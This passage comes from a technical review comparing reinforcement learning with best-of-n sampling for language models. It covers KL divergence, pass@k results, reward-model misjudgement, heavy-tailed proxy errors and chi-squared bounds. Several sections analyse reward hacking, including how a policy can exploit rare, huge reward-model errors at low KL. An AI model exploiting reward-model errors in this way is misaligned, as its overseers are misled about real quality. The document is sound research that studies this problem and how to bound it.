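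Results varied by task. On a hard graph-coloring puzzle, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL improved from 28% with one attempt to 30% with 1,024, while the starting model improved from 4% to 40%. On three other puzzles, the first version of ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model at the largest number of attempts tested.

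Some of the gains and losses are due to chance. A model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average has only a 63% probability of solving it in any one set of 8,192. But chance alone wouldn't favour losses over gains, so the imbalance is probably real. ProRL seems to have reached some new answers but lost access to a larger number of old ones.

### Where training found something new

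Standard RL struggles with problems that the initial model cannot solve. If all the sampled responses to a problem fail, they receive the same reward, and GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems that most need a new approach.

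Partial credit is one way around this. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a family of programming puzzles with its own syntax, based on an old Flash game about sorting robots. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward got nowhere. The researchers then tried two stages:

1. For about 100 steps, they rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. The model began to earn partial credit but still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles.
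2. They switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%, and then it rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

The trained model solved all the test puzzles. This is the clearest case of training that led to something better after a long stretch, here 450 steps, that appeared fruitless. If KL grew during that stretch, a comparison partway through would have made the training look wasteful.

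The initial model had no successes in 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below 3 in 12,800. A policy that always succeeds must then have a KL of at least 8.4 nats, and best-of-n would need thousands of samples per puzzle. That is still fewer than the 60,000 samples that Gao and colleagues drew. But the true success rate may be far lower, and then best-of-n would have needed too many samples to be practical.

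Breaking a task into steps also helps. In *h1* (2025), a model trained on gradually longer chains of school math problems beat its starting model on chains longer than any in training, even with 128 attempts. RL on single problems did not extend what the model could initially solve.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation for such gains, arguing that RL may create a new ability without adding new knowledge by making each step of a long solution more reliable. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the initial model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step's reliability to 95%, the success rate rises to 36%. Best-of-n would need about 465,000 samples from the initial model to match that.

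This kind of learning also uses more KL than the success rate requires. If each step is a single choice between right and wrong, the trained policy has a KL of 9.9 nats, but a 36% success rate requires only 4.3 nats. Much of the difference comes from getting later steps right after an earlier mistake, which doesn't help on this problem. But it would help on every other problem that uses those steps, so the extra KL may be worth having.

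### The dispute in 2026

Cai and colleagues tested ordinary RL on five models and found that it lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points on average. Their own method raised it by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 hard problems, trained the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to them, and then continued with GRPO. The model first solved ten of these problems after slightly more than 32 attempts, and the other ten were just beyond what it could solve in 256 attempts. Because the new solutions came partly from the stronger model, the result doesn't show what RL can reach by itself. Yue and colleagues had also found that learning from a stronger model's reasoning raised pass@k at every k.

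Two later reports agree that ordinary RL mostly makes existing solutions more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. The initial model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, although the paper also reports a modest gain in reasoning from sustained training. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an initial model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and its RL-trained version solved 19. The team cancelled a longer run because of this result, but noted that they had not tried ProRL's recipe and that a very different recipe might still let RL solve problems the initial model could not.

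In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, which raised its single-attempt success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated responses with the initial model, but inserted the RL model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. These insertions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the initial model's likely responses even likelier, without using the RL model, did not recover it. RL therefore did more than sharpen the initial distribution, even if it mainly changed a few token choices.

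Replacing a small share of tokens can still add a lot of KL. At each replaced position, the hybrid picks a token other than the initial model's most likely token, so its probability under the initial model was at most one half. By the chain rule, each replacement adds at least log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Responses averaged 6,217 tokens, about 250 of them replaced, so the hybrid's KL from the initial model is at least 170 nats. The hybrid solved 18.4% of the problems with one attempt. The initial model solved 30% with 16 attempts, so best-of-16 with a perfect checker would solve more problems with a KL of at most 1.84 nats.

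The RL model may have a much lower KL than the hybrid, because it doesn't always sample its most likely token. But the calculation shows that a policy can use a hundred times as much KL as best-of-n to solve problems that best-of-n can also solve easily.

The dispute is about which answers RL can reach, and none of these tests compares the KL of RL and best-of-n at the same gold reward. Together they suggest that RL sometimes reaches answers that sampling would find only after a very large number of attempts, mostly when the training gives partial credit or uses a series of tasks of increasing difficulty. Ordinary training seldom reaches such answers. Researchers measured the KL gap in runs that used ordinary PPO, without partial credit or a graded series of tasks.

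### Reward models far from their training data

Moving far from the initial policy is also risky when the reward is a learned model. Gao and colleagues trained the proxies in their main runs on about 180,000 responses. Any kind of response that the initial policy writes less than once in 180,000 samples would probably be missing from that data, and a policy needs at least 12 nats to write only responses of that kind. Best-of-60,000 stays below that, at 10 nats, while RL can go well past it. RL's KL may come mostly from familiar wording that the proxy still judges well, so passing 12 nats doesn't guarantee that the proxy will misjudge the responses. But Nakano and colleagues suspected that their reward model's training data favoured best-of-n.

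Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found reward models that suit best-of-n but not RL. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, as the initial policy for both methods. They tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling, and also tested 17 of these with PPO. The next table gives the average score on standard tasks for five of the 17. They tested the two methods on different sets of tasks, so only scores in the same column are comparable. The initial policy scored 54.1 on the PPO tasks.

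| Reward model built from | Preference data | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The reward model in the first row was the best of the 17 for best-of-16, but PPO with it hardly improved on the initial policy. The one in the last row was among the worst for best-of-16 but among the best for PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same family as the policy and be trained on prompts similar to those used in RL. Benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-16 results well, with a correlation of 0.87, but above a moderate level it was little help in predicting PPO results.

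These results fit the idea that a reward model can rank the initial policy's responses well and then misjudge the new ones that training produces, but they don't prove it. The second and last rows used the same preference data, so distance from that data can't be the whole explanation. The Llama-based models might instead have scored the policy's responses too similarly for PPO to learn much under a fixed KL penalty. But these models still lagged when Malik and colleagues tried a weaker penalty. Checking each reward model's accuracy on the trained policy's responses, at several values of KL, would separate the two explanations.

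## Is it fair to compare the two methods at equal KL?

RL usually uses far more KL than best-of-n, mostly on answers that best-of-n could also reach. Whether that counts against RL depends on what KL is being used to measure. Researchers use it as a proxy for how hard a method has optimized, how much of its earlier ability a model may have lost, and how likely a policy is to exploit errors in the reward model. A comparison at equal KL can be fair for one of these purposes and misleading for another.

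### The amount of optimization

Within a single method, plotting gold reward against KL gave Gao and colleagues smooth, predictable curves. But they conclude that researchers should not use KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods, because the link between KL and reward can fail in two ways:

- Some changes to a policy add KL without raising the proxy reward or the gold reward.
- A tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly while adding very little KL.

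In the 2023 conference version, Gao and colleagues say only that changes of the first kind "may exist". Such changes clearly can exist, and the habits of phrasing in Section 5 are an example. As an example of the second kind, suppose the initial policy writes some type of response one time in a million, and training raises this to one in a hundred. Users would see it 10,000 times as often, but the KL would be only 0.08 nats, less than half that of best-of-2.

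There is still a good case for comparing the methods at equal KL. A KL penalty subtracts reward for every nat, so a developer who trains with one has asked for low KL. If the penalty is 0.1 reward units per nat, a policy with a KL of 32 nats loses 3.2 units. If the ideal policy gets the same reward with 2.75 nats, it loses only 0.28, so the trained policy falls about 2.9 units short on the objective it was trained to maximize. The theoretical limit from Section 3 is also the same for every method that starts from the same policy and reward, so it's fair to ask how close each method comes to it. The case is weaker for the main 2022 runs, which had no KL penalty.

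Equal KL is a fair basis for comparing how efficiently two methods turn KL into reward, but not for comparing how hard they optimize. Gao and colleagues suggest measuring that by the proxy reward instead, since both methods directly increase it. Comparing gold rewards at equal proxy reward shows how much of each method's apparent success is real, but not how much the model has changed in other ways.

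### Lost abilities

Best-of-n doesn't change the weights, so switching it off restores the initial model exactly. RL changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. These comparisons measure KL only on prompts for the task in question, which leaves out any change on other tasks. A model trained on summaries could have a large KL on summaries and almost none on arithmetic, or the reverse.

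The best evidence for using KL in this comparison is the digit-recognition experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, in which forgetting closely followed KL on the new task. But they compared ways of training a network, and best-of-n involves no training.

Even when KL is measured on the right prompts, it guarantees little about a policy's accuracy. Suppose the initial model answers 80% of arithmetic questions correctly. A policy that gives only the model's wrong answers, in their original proportions, has a KL of log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.6 nats, about half that of best-of-64. Another policy could have a KL of 32 nats because it words its answers differently, and still get 80% right.

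Anyone worried about lost abilities can test for them on tasks outside the training set and compare methods at an equal drop in performance on those tasks. Best-of-n leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it wins trivially if the user turns it on only for its intended task. It is more useful to compare an RL model with a model trained to imitate best-of-n, such as BoNBoN, because training has changed the weights of both.

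### Is RL riskier than filtering?

KL penalties are mainly meant to keep a policy in the region where the reward model is still accurate. In the 2022 forum discussion under Buck's post, commenters argued over whether RL's larger KL makes it riskier than filtering (sampling many outputs and keeping those that score well). Davidad considered RL riskier because he thought it breaks the correlation between looking right and being right. Buck replied that in the 2022 experiment, RL and best-of-n had a similar relationship between proxy and gold reward.

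Another commenter, LawrenceC, agreed but noted that RL has much more KL than best-of-n at the same proxy reward. Davidad objected that this would not hold with a penalty on KL from the initial policy. LawrenceC pointed to the runs with such a penalty, where the KL was still much larger, and davidad withdrew the objection.

Buck's main point was that the size of the KL alone doesn't tell you which method does worse at a given proxy reward, because that depends on how proxy and true reward are jointly distributed. He therefore saw no particular reason to expect RL to be worse. Erik Jenner suspected that filtering might seem safer only because nobody filters hard enough to match the ratings an RL model gets. Rohin Shah expected filtering to have more trouble than RL with extreme outputs, because filtering can raise the score only by picking increasingly unusual samples, while RL can change how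 the model produces its answers.

An example from LawrenceC shows how much the joint distribution matters. A model writes a million ordinary sentences and one adversarial sentence, all with equal probability. The ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, but the reward model wrongly scores the adversarial one at 100,000. Keeping only sentences that score above 99 returns the adversarial sentence about 100 times in a million, while best-of-64 returns it about 64 times in a million.

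Exponential tilting, the policy with the least KL for its proxy reward, is far more dangerous here than filtering. To keep the bad sentence below half of the output, λ has to be above about 7,200. At that λ, the best ordinary sentence gains only 1.4% in probability relative to the worst ordinary one, so the policy hardly improves. Capping the reward at 100 would remove the problem.

The 2022 experiment can't resolve the whole dispute, because Davidad was less concerned with how well a reward model predicts people's clicks than with how well those clicks reflect what people would conclude after long deliberation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

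### The same KL with very different risks

Best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely as it was under the initial policy, a safeguard that KL doesn't capture. If the initial policy produces something dangerous one time in a million, best-of-64 produces it at most 64 times in a million. A trained policy with the same KL of 3.17 nats could produce it 27% of the time. LawrenceC made a related point about quantilizers, which sample from the top fraction of the initial policy's outputs and which best-of-n approximates. Quantilizers give the highest expected reward under a limit on how much any possible harm can increase.

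KL is an even weaker safeguard when the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxy rewards that equal the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward, a KL close to zero, and no more true reward than the initial policy.

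To build such a policy, one makes responses with extreme errors slightly more common and leaves the rest almost alone. Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ when t is large:

- Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds about 15 to the average reward, for 0.15 nats.
- Raising the probability of rewards above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 10,000 adds about 150, for 0.003 nats.

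The more extreme policy gets ten times the gain with about a fiftieth of the KL. Nearly all its responses are what the initial policy would have written, so true reward barely changes.

Best-of-n can't do this at low KL because raising a probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 10,000 would take an enormous n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that best-of-n's proxy gain grows at most as a power of log n for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. This limit on proxy gain doesn't guarantee a better answer. Kwa and colleagues also show that selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields no gain in true reward if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail.

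These results prove that harmful low-KL policies can exist, not that RL finds them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that bounded rewards prevent the problem. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light ones. In one test, a search for high-scoring text found a response so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats. That policy's average reward would rise by less than 0.03, far less than ordinary selection would gain for the same KL.

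If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy under KL-penalized RL grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of the true reward in practice.

### Chi-squared divergence

KL misses these risks because it grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose limiting the chi-squared divergence instead. This is C − 1 (some papers use half that), where C is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new policy's responses. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in the KL average but as 1,000 in C.

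Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show why this matters for reward models. Suppose a reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the initial policy's responses, which resemble its training data. The average error on the new policy's responses equals the average over the initial policy's responses of the error times π/π₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

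average absolute error under π ≤ √C · ε.

Chi-squared divergence limits how much accuracy the reward model can lose as the policy changes. KL alone does not, because a policy with very little KL can still shift probability to rare responses where the reward model's errors are huge.

For best-of-n, C depends only on n, just as KL does. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for a wider family of divergences, which reduces here to C = n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. Like the standard KL formula, it is an upper bound. For best-of-64, C is about 32, so the average error is at most 5.7ε. If rewards are normally distributed, the tilted policy with the same proxy gain has a C of about 243, which raises the limit to 15.6ε. Best-of-64 therefore has a much tighter limit on reward error, though it uses slightly more KL. No policy with that gain can have a C below about 31, so best-of-64 is also close to optimal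 for chi-squared.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about true reward. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the initial policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)(C − 1))],

with each gain in standard deviations. For best-of-64 with normally distributed proxy rewards, this rules out a loss of true reward when r is above 0.91. The tilted policy needs an r above 0.989. The guarantee covers the worst case, and real policies may do much better. If proxy and true reward are jointly normal, both policies gain true reward at any positive correlation.

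The same paper tests a chi-squared penalty on a language model, with a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Across five training runs at the best penalty strength, the median true reward was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty. The initial policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. Both penalties prevented this drop, but the difference between them is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), so the result is only weak evidence that the chi-squared penalty is better.

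The drawback of limiting chi-squared by choosing n is that n sets both the amount of computation and the strength of optimization, so extra samples eventually do harm (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*). On GSM8K math problems, with an imperfect reward model, accuracy rose with n and then fell. Their alternative samples from the policy that best trades proxy reward against chi-squared. It sets the strength of optimization separately, and its accuracy stayed roughly level as the number of samples grew.

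However, chi-squared doesn't make the comparison between RL and best-of-n fair. It counts changes in wording that affect neither reward far more heavily than KL does. The 100 irrelevant features in Section 5's example add 18 nats to the KL but multiply C by e³⁶, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. C is also practically impossible to estimate from samples for policies this far from the initial one.

### The cost of each answer

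A user may care more about compute than about KL divergence. Suppose training an RL model takes as much compute as generating ten million responses. Best-of-64 generates 63 extra responses per answer, so RL uses less compute overall after about 159,000 answers, ignoring the compute for scoring. For a benchmark of a few hundred questions, best-of-n uses much less.

If each method generates only one response per prompt, best-of-n becomes best-of-1, which is the initial policy. RL is then the better method if it improves on that policy at all, even in WebGPT, where best-of-64 had outperformed RL.

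### One example on several axes

The ranking can depend on the axis used to compare the policies, even when the policies stay the same. In a made-up example, best-of-64, tilting and a trained policy have the same proxy gain and normally distributed rewards. The trained policy shifts the rewards exactly as tilting does, but it also changes irrelevant features, which raises its KL to about ten times that of best-of-64.

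| | Best-of-64 | Tilted policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain in standard deviations | 2.34 | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| KL in nats | 3.17 | 2.75 | 32 |
| C (chi-squared plus one) | 32 | 243 | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Largest factor by which a response becomes likelier | 64 | No limit | No limit |
| Samples per answer | 64 | 1, if a network can represent it | 1 |

All three policies gain 1.9 standard deviations of gold reward if gold and proxy reward are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8 and the irrelevant features are independent of both. The tilted policy has the lowest KL, and best-of-64 has the lowest C. People can readily build only best-of-64 and the trained policy, and of these the trained policy needs fewer samples.

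If the trained policy's gain grows as √KL, best-of-n gains much more reward at equal KL. At 3.17 nats, best-of-64 gains 2.34 standard deviations and the trained policy gains 0.74. But when each method draws one sample per answer, the trained policy gains 2.34 and best-of-n gains nothing.

### A protocol for measuring the gap

Equal KL remains the right basis for asking why RL is less KL-efficient. No study so far has combined all the measurements needed for a clean answer, but a team could do so with existing tools:

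1. Use the same initial policy, prompts, length limit and sampling temperature for both methods.
2. Draw about 10,000 responses per prompt from the initial policy, and score each with the proxy and with a separate gold reward that no optimizer sees. This one set of samples gives both the best-of-n curve and the theoretical limit for the proxy reward. Tilting the same samples by gold reward shows how much better a perfect proxy would have done.
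3. Train RL policies with a wide range of KL penalties, including none. Tune the learning rate and batch size for each penalty, check that the penalty's gradient is correct, and continue until reward and KL level off. Repeat each setting with several random seeds.
4. Measure KL over whole responses by summing the next-token KLs, and give error bars that cover both prompts and seeds. For best-of-n, correct the standard formula where answers are short or scores tie.
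5. Plot proxy reward and gold reward against KL in separate panels with the same KL scale, and draw the theoretical limit in the proxy panel. A third panel of gold against proxy reward shows whether the methods exploit the reward model differently.
6. Report the ratio of the two methods' KLs at several gold rewards that both reach before their peaks, along with the samples per answer, the cost of training, and scores on unrelated tasks.
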